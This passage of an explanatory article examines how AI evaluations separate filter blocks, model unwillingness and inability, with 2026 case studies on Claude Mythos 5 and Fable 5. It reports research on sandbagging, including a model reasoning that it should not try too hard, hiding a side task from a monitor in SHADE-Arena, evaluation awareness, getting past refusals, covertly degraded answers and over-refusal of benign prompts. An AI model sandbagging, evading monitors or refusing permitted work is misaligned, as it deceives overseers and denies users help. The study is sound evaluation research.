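The separation is less clear in ordinary use. The altered models sometimes refused even to explain or detect harm, and the researchers found that these abilities remained only after getting around the refusals. Further training on harmful examples also largely restored the harmful answers. The method had damaged the models' mechanism for producing such answers more than the knowledge behind them, so it gives weaker safety from inability than if the models had never learned the material.

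### Refusal before safety training

Base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained, refuse some harmful requests even though they have only learned to continue text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

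In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction from the chat version also controlled refusal in the base version. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base models already had. In the third, LLaMA 1 7B, removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing. When the researchers changed this model's activations to push it towards refusal, it often claimed that it did not understand or was unable to help. Such replies look like inability, but they appeared only because of the researchers' change.

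Some of these refusals may have come from the training data. Text from the web can include ChatGPT's refusals, and developers sometimes filter pre-training data or add examples of instructions and answers. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, which is harder to explain this way because nearly all its data predates ChatGPT. Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% in a follow-up check.

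Other models fit the usual expectation better. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal in the base version of OLMo, and a working refusal direction only after the first stage of post-training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found an early refusal direction in a base model, but its similarity to the later one stayed at only about 0.15 through 13 late checkpoints of pre-training, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. How much of refusal comes from pre-training seems to vary between models.

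Pre-training also influences where refusal later fails. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training twice each, with the examples in a different order each time. Two copies of the same base model failed on almost exactly the same jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for base models from separate runs on the same data. The link from recognising harm to refusing may therefore fail on different requests in different models, even if a developer trains them in the same way.

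### Making the link more reliable

Safety from understanding requires a model to recognise harm and to refuse reliably when it does. Llama-3.1-8B carried out most of the harmful tasks with tools even though its activations still distinguished them from harmless ones, so better recognition would have done little to make it refuse.

Training a model so that refusal does not depend on a single direction can strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a method on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. After training, each model had four to six directions, and adding any one of them could make it refuse many harmless requests. If an attack suppresses one direction, the others may still produce a refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* reports that training on refusals with varied opening words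 can have a similar benefit. But both methods help only if the model recognises the harm in time to refuse, which Phi-4-mini did not do with encoded text.

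## Cases that fit more than one category

Many systems have several defences against the same harmful request. A filter may block a question that the model behind it would also have declined or couldn't have answered. The defence that acts first hides the others, an effect called masking, so an evaluator sees one block and can't tell what lies behind it.

In the formula H = C × P × A, masking means that at least two factors are 0, so the system has no gate under the counterfactual definition. This is correct, but it doesn't much help a developer decide which defence to relax. Each defence looks unnecessary when tested alone because another still blocks the harm, but relaxing all of them would let the harm through.

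Jordan's figures for Claude Opus 5 illustrate how much masking can hide. The model refused 80.8% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, and its filter stopped another 16.3%. Without the filter, the model might have refused all, some or none of that 16.3%, so its own refusal rate could be anywhere from 80.8% to 97.1%. Only a rerun without the filter would narrow the range.

### One model under two names

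Anthropic made such a comparison possible in June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, at first organisations that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives test results for both forms.

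The classifiers made no measurable difference for ordinary harmful requests. On prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, Mythos 5 avoided giving harmful help 97.09% of the time without the classifiers, and Fable 5 did so 96.94% of the time with them, a gap within the margin of error. The model's own training must have stopped most of these requests, whether or not a classifier would have stopped them too.

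In cybersecurity, by contrast, Mythos 5 carried out many of the tasks in Anthropic's tests when its safeguards were off. The tasks involve finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. The table compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8.

| Test | What the figure measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
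| ExploitBench | Steps towards an exploit reached within three tries | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model found a flaw and gained some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced on one try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Anthropic did not publish separate scores for Fable 5. It concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 because Fable 5's classifiers fired consistently in all the cyber tests. On ExploitBench, for example, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The conclusion is reasonable, but the flag came after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5, the stronger model, had already done some of the work when Opus 4.8 took over. A separate score for Fable 5 would have shown how much that work helped.

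### Two gates at once

With a fallback, a blocked request still gets an answer, so the formula for harm needs another term. Let S be 1 if the stronger model would give harmful help with a request that reached it, and let W be 1 if the weaker model would. Then

H = P × S + (1 − P) × W.

When a user asks Fable 5 for a Firefox exploit that Mythos 5 can write and Opus 4.8 cannot, S is 1, W is 0 and the filter sets P to 0, so no harm results. If the filter let the request pass, the stronger model would write the exploit. If the filter still blocked the request but the weaker model had gained the ability, that model would write it. Because preventing harm depends on both the filter and the weaker model's inability, the counterfactual definition gives no single answer, and Anthropic has to maintain both safeguards.

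Inability does not always limit the weaker model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it takes over. That fits the Firefox results but not CyberGym, where Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as Mythos 5. On tasks Opus 4.8 can do, safety depends on its own filters and refusals.

Opus 4.8's usual safeguards are weaker than Fable 5's. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get several models to complete short cyber tasks. The tasks were easy enough for earlier models that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks and Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards, to complete 57%. A simple request that falls back may therefore reach a model that is easier to misuse, and the fallback prevents nothing when W is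 1.

Anthropic claims only that, with the fallback, Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, which the public could already use. Whether the system is safe depends on what counts as harm. If any harmful help counts, Fable 5 is about as safe on these tasks as Opus 4.8. If only help that people could not already get counts, the filter and the fallback together may be enough to make it safe.

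### How a filter can hide an ability

Anthropic let a few outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, test Mythos 5 itself. Other testers had only the public release, Fable 5, whose filter affected their scores. Fable 5 refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the refused ones, according to its results page, *Claude Fable 5* (2026). *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about the independent tests, also gives Vals AI's scores with every refusal counted as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) makes the same comparison for the model's successor, released in September.

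| Test | Model | Score with fallback answers | Score with refusals or fallbacks as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Mythos 5 has the same weights and scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, so someone who saw only Fable 5's lower score would be wrong to conclude that the model is poor at science and therefore poses little danger in that field. Under the counterfactual definition, the missing answers are due to the filter and not a lack of ability, because they appear when the filter changes and the model stays the same.

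The higher score, 93.18%, has a different fault because it combines the work of two models. The gap between the two scores implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. The higher score is a fair estimate of what a customer who has set up the fallback will get, but it doesn't measure Fable 5's knowledge of the subjects its filter covers.

An average score can also hide a filter's effect almost completely. The Vals Index, a combined score, barely changed when refusals counted as failures, although Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing organisation, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had put the figure for ordinary use at under 5% of sessions. How much a filter weakens a model's results therefore depends heavily on the mix of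 questions in the test.

SRE Bench is an extreme case, since 195 of its 262 tasks involved a fallback. The two scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, and that the combined system solved 32 of the other 195, or 16%. The flagged tasks may be harder, so this gap does not prove that the fallback models are much weaker.

Anthropic could make a cleaner comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, because it had access to both forms of the model. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. About a fifth of Fable 5's attempts triggered a fallback. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights and were tested on the same tasks, so apart from chance variation between runs, the classifiers probably account for most of the 3.7-point gap between them.

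A developer can also change a filter without changing the model, as Anthropic did in the August update that cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had launched the model with a wide safety margin so that people could use it for other work while the company refined the classifier. That margin blocked many requests that were almost certainly harmless. Experts inside and outside the company advised on the new rules.

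Anthropic had changed only the classifier, but users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and many clinical questions. A tester who compared biology scores from June and September might wrongly conclude that the model had learned more biology. The effect on safety is harder to judge, because Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research, but its announcement gave no figure for how many it misses.

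### Worse answers without notice

One of Fable 5's safeguards was at first invisible to users. Anthropic was concerned that other companies would use the model to build equally powerful systems without comparable safeguards. It therefore decided to make Fable 5 less useful for developing leading AI models, including work on the systems and chips used to train them. The original policy, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, ruled out both a fallback and a notice to the user. It named three methods for making the answers worse:

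- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** shift the model's activations while it runs, as researchers do when they add a refusal direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that the operator can switch on when needed.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought a hidden safeguard could target fewer requests and let it release the model sooner. It called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised. Anthropic now sends flagged requests about AI development to another model, and the user can see when this happens.

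The hidden version is hard to place in one category. From outside it looked like inability, because the model would attempt the task and do it badly. Anthropic says early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning. But the full ability was still in the weights, and some part of the system had to select which requests would get a worse answer. If it had not selected a request, the user would have received the model's best work.

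By the counterfactual definition, the part that picks out the requests is a gate, so this is mainly a case of safety from filters, although nothing blocked or rerouted the exchange as a filter usually does. The lowered ability is also a gate, because if the steering had been too weak to spoil an answer, the user would have got the help even though the safeguard had flagged the request. A fallback has the same two gates, but it uses Opus 4.8 instead of a weakened version of the model.

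The definition does not consider secrecy, which people objected to most. Interconnects called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade these requests, as it did for biology. Interconnects also suspected that the policy had more to do with protecting Anthropic's market position than with safety. That suspicion is about the company's motive, so it would also apply to a visible filter on the same requests.

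Keeping the safeguard secret made the model harder to evaluate, even if the motive was good. A tester can leave visible refusals out of a score or report them separately, as Vals AI did, but can't do this with answers that are worse for no apparent reason. Outside tests run in Fable 5's first days may therefore have measured the safeguard instead of the model's skill at AI development. Someone who stole the weights would have had the model's full ability, however weak it looked in those tests.

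### Saying "can't" and meaning "won't"

A model's stated reason for refusing can also be wrong. "I can't help with that" may mean that the model is unable to do a task or that it declines to, so the phrase is weak evidence of inability. For example, the base version of LLaMA 1 often produced claims that it was unable to help only because researchers had changed its activations.

Researchers with access to a model's weights may be able to tell "should not" from "cannot" more reliably than by reading the model's words, since the study of 11 kinds of refusal found different activation directions for the two. This might not expose a false "cannot", because the activations may partly reflect the words the model is about to write, which would be the same whether or not the claim was true.

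The counterfactual definition does not depend on the model's statements about itself. An evaluator can change A, usually by testing a helpful-only version, and see whether it completes the task. If it does, refusal was preventing completion and the claim of inability was false. If it tries and fails, the refusal may have been hiding a real inability, or the model may have an ability that the evaluator failed to elicit.

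### Failing a test on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's real ability, is harder to notice than a false claim of inability because there is no refusal to investigate, only a weak or wrong answer that a less capable model might give. An AI system might sandbag a test of dangerous abilities because a high score would lead its developer to add restrictions.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 2,440 records from tests of Mythos 5. Of these, 240 came from tests of AI research, 500 from cyber tasks and 1,700 from tests related to biological weapons. The company had used a helpful-only version of the model for the biological tests, because ordinary refusals would have lowered the scores. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated each record for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. A researcher then examined all nine records that scored above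 a low threshold.

In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then made a real effort. In another, the model decided against a trick that would have made a program appear faster than it was. The remaining two came closest to sandbagging. Their task involved getting past the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not try too hard. Anthropic could not tell whether this made the answers worse, because the task required a compromise between conflicting goals, and models often make similar compromises for ordinary reasons.

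Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final version of Mythos 5. But only 740 of the records came from that version, and the review relied on another model to notice signs of sandbagging in the text. If Mythos 5 had given a plausible wrong answer and written nothing about its reasons, the review could easily have missed it. The review did not measure how often it would miss such answers.

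There is some reason to think Mythos 5 would have left signs if it had been sandbagging. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a second model that monitors it. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task despite instructions not to. With a better prompt, found by an automated search, it succeeded 9.2% of the time, so the first result had understated its ability to hide what it was doing. The difference can be explained without sandbagging, since the better prompt worked mainly by keeping the side task out of the written reasoning.

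To sandbag only in tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. Anthropic estimated how often Mythos 5 recognises tests by using probes, translating its activations into short written explanations, and asking it afterwards to estimate the chance that it was being tested. All three methods found high rates in Anthropic's behavioural tests, but they agreed only weakly with one another, so the true rate is uncertain.

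Recognising a test does not always lower a model's score. In one biological test, the helpful-only version recognised the task as an evaluation and gave that as one of its reasons for helping. A model that behaves this way would look more dangerous in tests than it is in ordinary use.

In the formula, a sandbagging model has C = 1 and A = 0, because it could do the task if it tried. Under the counterfactual definition, the gate is therefore the model's willingness, even if the result looks like inability. But the definition does not distinguish between a model that holds back because its answer could help someone build a weapon and one that holds back because a good answer would bring new restrictions. Only the first motive resembles safety from understanding. A model with the second motive has no reason to hold back after testing, so its poor score is no evidence that it will be safe in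 use.

Testers can reduce the problem by measuring an ability on harmless work that needs the same skills. The strongest single sign Anthropic found that Mythos 5 might help develop new biological weapons came from an exercise in protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence with Mythos 5's help. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three pairs that had one. A model has no safety reason to hold back on a task like this, but one trying to avoid restrictions might still work out what the test was for and do worse on purpose.

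A model's unwillingness is harder to remove for testing than a filter, which an operator can switch off. Evaluators have to train the unwillingness away, and the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still had some reluctance after this training. Anthropic thinks the effect on its results was small, because that version generally helped with dangerous tasks even when it expressed concern about them. Still, a helpful-only model's failure is weaker evidence of inability than the name suggests, because the model may still have been reluctant.

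## How an evaluation can tell the three apart

The harm rate in a test is the product of three shares, which an evaluator can try to measure separately. Let p be the share of harmful requests that pass the filters, a the share of those that the model agrees to, and c the share of those that it carries out competently. Then

harm rate = p × a × c.

This is the earlier formula, H = C × P × A, applied to a whole set of requests instead of a single exchange.

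### Three systems that all score 2%

Suppose three systems each give harmful help with 2% of the requests in a test. In each system, one share is 0.02 and the other two are 1. The last three columns show the harm rate after a single change.

| System | p | a | c | Harm rate | Filter removed | Willingness trained in | Ability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
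| Unwilling | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 2% | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Unable | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% |

Each change is disastrous for one system and harmless for the other two.

Most real systems have a mixture of defences. If all three shares are 0.27, the harm rate is again about 2%, but losing any one defence raises it only to about 7%, and losing two raises it to 27%.

The shares also depend on one another, so an evaluator can't predict the effect of a change by dividing one of them out. Suppose that a filter lets through 300 of 1,000 requests, and that the model agrees to 60 of these and carries out 20 competently. The harm rate is 2%, and dividing by p = 0.3 gives an estimate of 6.7% without the filter. But nobody has seen what the model does with the 700 blocked requests. The rate without the filter could be anywhere from 2%, if the model refused or failed at all of them, to 72%, if it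 carried out all of them competently. The five steps below narrow that range.

### Step 1: find where the exchange stopped

The cheapest evidence is the record that comes back with each response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three signals for Claude:

- A classifier's block arrives as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal".
- A request that fails a check on its input, such as a copyright check, produces an error.
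- The model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text.

The three-way list differs from the June 2026 guide, in which Bricken and colleagues wrote that the model's own refusals also carry the "refusal" signal. Anthropic's newer page, *Stop reasons and fallback*, attributes the signal to safety classifiers, so the list is probably right for current models. An evaluator can check by sending a few requests that the model usually declines in its own words and seeing whether those refusals carry the signal. The check is worth repeating because Anthropic is still moving more of its refusal handling to this signal.

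If a classifier stops an answer midway, the partial text usually shows whether the model had started to help. There is no such evidence when the classifier stops the exchange before any output. Evaluators can easily lose the partial text, because the service leaves out the first model's partial text when a customer has set up a fallback and receives answers whole instead of word by word.

Several ambiguities remain even with a complete record:

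- The policy area named in a block doesn't explain the decision, and Anthropic says that harmless work can trigger a block in most areas.
- Later turns that go straight to the fallback model carry no marker of a switch, so the evaluator has to read the log of attempts to see which model answered.
- Claude sometimes returns an empty reply with the signal for a normal ending, typically after a tool has returned a result. A program that treats every empty reply as a refusal will count these as safe behaviour.

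Other companies' records also have gaps. In a 2024 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *The refusal in the API is always null*, a programmer showed GPT-4o mini declining a request in plain words while the field for refusals stayed empty. OpenAI can also block a user's identifier after a clear violation of its policies, and later GPT-5 requests under that identifier return an error. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account may therefore measure the effect of the account's history instead of the system's response to each request.

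An evaluation that records filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals can find a large difference between the two. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for AI agents that do biological research, in which some tasks are routine and others conceal a hazard. LatchBio's company article about the results, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, reports that filters blocked 40% of all tasks before the agent could decide whether to refuse, and that the agents themselves refused another 20%. The proportions vary by developer. LatchBio later found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model rather than a filter.

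A recorded block can still have several causes. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* notes that developers may use input classifiers, output classifiers and probes, and that an outside tester sees the same kind of block from all of them. At best, this step shows which part acted first, but not whether another part would have stopped the same request.

### Step 2: try a harmless task in the same form

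If a model gives no harmful help with requests in a certain form, the evaluator should check whether the model can handle that form at all. For an agent, the evaluator can test a harmless version of the attack, as in the comparison of Agent-E and Skyvern.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, did this with encoded text. They asked five models to decode harmless texts and harmful instructions in the same ciphers. Decoding has one right answer, so a program could score it by exact match, without a judge's opinion about harm. The quantity of interest is

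gap = share of harmless texts decoded − share of harmful texts decoded.

On four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of the harmless texts exactly and 46% of the harmful ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded 1% of each. Gemini's near-zero score on harmful texts is not evidence of caution, because it did just as badly on the harmless ones.

Even a large gap may come partly from decoding errors rather than refusals. With one cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% to 64%, and a second measure, which gives credit for partly correct text, fell from 1.00 to 0.65, as one would expect if the model had declined about a third of the texts outright. With another cipher, exact matches fell almost as far, from 90% to 58%, but the second measure fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. In many of those failures, the model must have decoded most of the harmful text and got some of it wrong.

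An even simpler test measures only comprehension. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models with harmful requests in seven languages and separately asked them to summarise the goal of each request in English. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but only 10% to 48% in four languages with little text on the web. If a model can't tell what a user wants, its refusal can't come from recognising the harm.

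If a model can do a harmless task in the same form as a harmful request, such as decoding a cake recipe, then difficulty with the form is not what prevents harm. The model may still lack the specialised knowledge, for example of nerve agents, that the harmful version requires. Failure on the harmless task is somewhat more informative, though the evaluator may not have tried hard enough to bring out the ability.

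### Step 3: change one part, with permission

The most direct way to test a gate is to change it, which requires authorised access to a system with its filters off, a helpful-only model, or both.

Three runs on the same requests are enough to estimate all three shares. Suppose that a helpful-only model without filters gives competent harmful help with 50% of requests, the ordinary model without filters with 10%, and the complete system with 2%. Then

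c = 50% = 0.5,

a = 10% / 50% = 0.2,

p = 2% / 10% = 0.2,

and the product is 0.02. These shares have a slightly different meaning from those in the opening formula. Here p is the share that the filter lets through among requests the model would otherwise have carried out, and a is the share that the ordinary model agrees to among requests it is able to carry out. For judging safety they are more useful, because a filter earns no credit for blocking requests that would have come to nothing anyway.

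The calculation assumes that helpful-only training removed all of the model's reluctance and none of its ability. If some reluctance remains, as it did in the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5, then c will be too low and a will be too high. The evaluator will attribute to inability some of the safety that refusal provided.

Filters are easier to change than models. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes two settings for approved customers of its AI service. One switches the filters off. The other, "annotate only", lets everything through but still returns the filter's labels. The second is better for an evaluation because a single run records both whether the filter would have blocked each request and what the model did with it. An evaluator can then count the requests that both defences would have stopped, a number that is otherwise hidden.

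A model may still refuse requests after its filter is turned off. In 2025 a customer of the same service disabled the content filters and still got refusals. Jha (2025), answering on Microsoft's support forum, inferred from the customer's settings that the model itself was probably refusing. The case fits the masking described earlier.

This step can establish that a particular part blocked a given set of requests, but a helpful-only model's failure doesn't prove inability. Most outside evaluators can't take this step, so they can only estimate ranges for p, a and c.

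### Step 4: use matched pairs

A matched pair is two prompts that are similar in form, one harmful and one harmless. If a system refuses both, its refusals don't depend on the harm. Such pairs can expose a general reluctance that would look like good judgement in a test of only harmful requests.

The biology prompts of Weidener and colleagues give an extreme example. Nine models refused at least 95% of a set of clearly dangerous prompts, so a test of those prompts alone would rate them about equally safe. On the benign prompts, their refusal rates ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The researchers' main measure is

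J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused,

which is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0 for a system that refuses both kinds equally often. Grok's score must be at least 0.92, and Kimi's can't be higher than 0.09.

Scores can fall below zero. LatchBio reports that in the tests of biological agents, the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. The filters were clearly reacting to something other than the danger the testers had hidden.

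Harmless controls are just as useful when a system complies. In the main experiment of Nawal and colleagues, each harmful request came with the address of a web page, and the model first decided whether to fetch it. When the researchers translated the requests into a language with little text on the web, four commercial models fetched the page for 73.3% of harmful requests, up from 39.1% in English. They fetched it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so the models had become less able to treat harmful and harmless requests differently, rather than freer in their use of tools generally.

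BioTIER (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, applies the same idea to sets of prompts instead of individual pairs. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts by hand. A system should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144, which are safe questions, some deliberately close to the boundary. The researchers ran 52 models ten times on every prompt.

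Refusals of the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the safe questions, the lowest score of any model, while most models answered more than 98%. The safe questions it refused were mostly on topics near the boundary, so its threshold for refusing seems to be too low, rather than it avoiding biology in general.

The two BioTIER sets are not matched one to one. The safe prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual, so a system could tell the sets apart by those features without understanding the danger. Closely matched pairs reduce this problem but can't remove it, because at least one word has to change to make a request harmless. An evaluator also can't tell from pairs which part of the system made the distinction without first separating filter blocks from the model's own refusals.

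### Step 5: look inside the model

If the weights are available, researchers can use the methods described earlier to check whether a model's activations register the harm in a request it answered. This distinguishes a model that did not recognise the harm from one that recognised it and helped anyway. Most of the models with tools did the latter in the experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues.

The result is only as reliable as the controls for wording. The step applies mainly to open-weight models. The companies behind the leading commercial models can run it themselves, but outsiders can't check the results.

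### Labelling outcomes more finely

Most evaluations give each answer one of two labels, harmful or not harmful. Nawal and colleagues show how much the second label can hide. In one experiment, models read a translated web page and had to answer in its language. The researchers then took answers that a judge had marked as not harmful, and a language model sorted them into four groups:

- A refusal rejects the task or offers a safe alternative.
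- A language deflection declines because of difficulty with the language.
- A realisation failure is an answer that is generic, confused or otherwise of no use for the task.
- A harm-like answer contains harmful help that the first judge missed.

The table gives the percentage of answers in each group.

| Models | Language of answer | Refusal | Language deflection | Realisation failure | Harm-like |
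|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight | Chinese | 50.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 12.6 |
| Small open-weight | Hindi | 30.5 | 25.7 | 39.0 | 4.8 |
| Small open-weight | Igbo | 8.9 | 19.3 | 69.6 | 2.2 |
| Small open-weight | Swahili | 25.0 | 16.9 | 54.7 | 3.5 |
| Commercial | Chinese | 76.6 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Commercial | Hindi | 77.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Commercial | Igbo | 81.3 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
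| Commercial | Swahili | 90.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

In Chinese and Hindi combined, 40.0% of the small models' apparently safe answers were refusals and 51.5% were deflections or failures. In every language, most of the commercial models' safe answers were refusals.

The distinction changes how to interpret another result. When the researchers translated the requests themselves into the four languages with the least text on the web, harmful answers from the small models fell from 64.3% to 52.7%. Refusals stayed at about a quarter of all answers, while failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The models had become less competent but no more cautious, so c in the formula had fallen while a had not.

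The exact percentages may be off because no person checked the sorting. Refusing is also hard to distinguish from failing, since a vague answer may come from a model that can't give more detail or from one that withholds it. If vague answers don't count as failures, the 51.5% drops to 34.5%, still a large share.

A different set of labels describes what models say when they decline. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. A language model first labelled what each answer did, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then help, or announce help and then decline. The models helped fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%. They did not comply in 77%, and a filter outside the model blocked 2%.

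The judge then labelled the reason given in each non-compliant answer. About 70% appealed to ethics or harm, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules, and 1% claimed that the model was unable to help. Models thus rarely present a refusal of a harmful request as inability, but inability may still have played a part, because the labels have no separate category for failed attempts. The stated reason may also be a habit of phrasing. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92%, but this is weak evidence about which model understood the requests better.

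An evaluation can also ask a model in advance whether it would refuse a request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had four models make this prediction, then sent the same request in a new conversation. The study used 300 requests, each in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

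Accuracy mixes two things, which Gondil separates with a measure from psychology,

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

Hits are the share of the model's refusals that it predicted, and false alarms are the share of the requests it answered for which it had predicted a refusal. The function z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Llama's d′ was 3.29 and Sonnet 4.5's was 3.25, so Llama could tell the requests it would refuse from those it would answer about as well as Sonnet 4.5 could. Llama was less accurate because it predicted refusal far too often.

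All four models were much worse at predicting their own refusals on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Sonnet 4.5 was right about 78% of the time on these requests, and GPT-5.2 between 66% and 69%. Evaluators most need help with such requests, so a model's forecasts are least useful there. Good forecasts also don't prove understanding, because a model could do well just by knowing which topics chatbots tend to refuse. A stronger test would check whether a model predicts its own refusals better than it predicts another model's.

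### Judges that score the wrong thing

Every label depends on a judge, and a judge that reacts to an answer's style can be badly wrong, as Failure First's keyword program was. BioTIER's scoring rules are a good attempt to avoid this. If the service's record contains a block, the answer counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three language models vote on whether the answer contains the specific content the user asked for. Warnings and disclaimers make no difference. The three judges agreed on about 96% of the answers they scored.

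These rules measure whether a system releases information, and Marshall and colleagues state that the rules do not measure whether the information is correct or usable. This makes it harder to tell refusal from inability. A weak model counts as complying if it invents a detailed but wrong procedure, and as refusing if it can offer only generalities, because the rules treat generic information as a refusal. An answer with no text and no readable reasoning also counts as a refusal, whatever the cause.

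How an evaluation defines refusal can reverse the ranking of two models. Gondil counted partial refusals, where a model declines one part of a request and helps with another, as refusals. When he counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting its own behavior fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, well below Llama's, which hardly changed. Results for the models that Yuan and colleagues trained to give safe partial answers will be especially sensitive to this choice, so evaluators need at least one label between refusing and helping.

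### Refusals prompted by suspicion of a test

If a model refuses because it suspects a test, the evaluation overstates how often it would refuse in ordinary use. Some reasoning models write that a request looks like a test and then decline it. But the suspicion might not be what caused the refusal, since an unusually blatant request both looks like a test and is easy to refuse.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, then held those neurons at their usual level for the other sentences. With 5,000 neurons held, the model almost stopped mentioning tests. It also refused less as they held more neurons.

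To check whether the model refused less because it no longer suspected a test, the researchers looked only at questions on which it had not mentioned a test either before or after the change. With 30,000 neurons held, refusals on these questions still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced them only to 54.5%. The loss of remarks about testing could not explain the drop, because the model had made none on these questions to begin with.

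Many of the neurons also turned out to push directly towards refusal. When the researchers preserved that push and suppressed the rest, refusals partly recovered while mentions of a test stayed rare. They divided the total drop in refusals into three parts:

- The loss of written remarks about a test explains 4% to 10%.
- The loss of the direct push towards refusal explains 48% to 57%.
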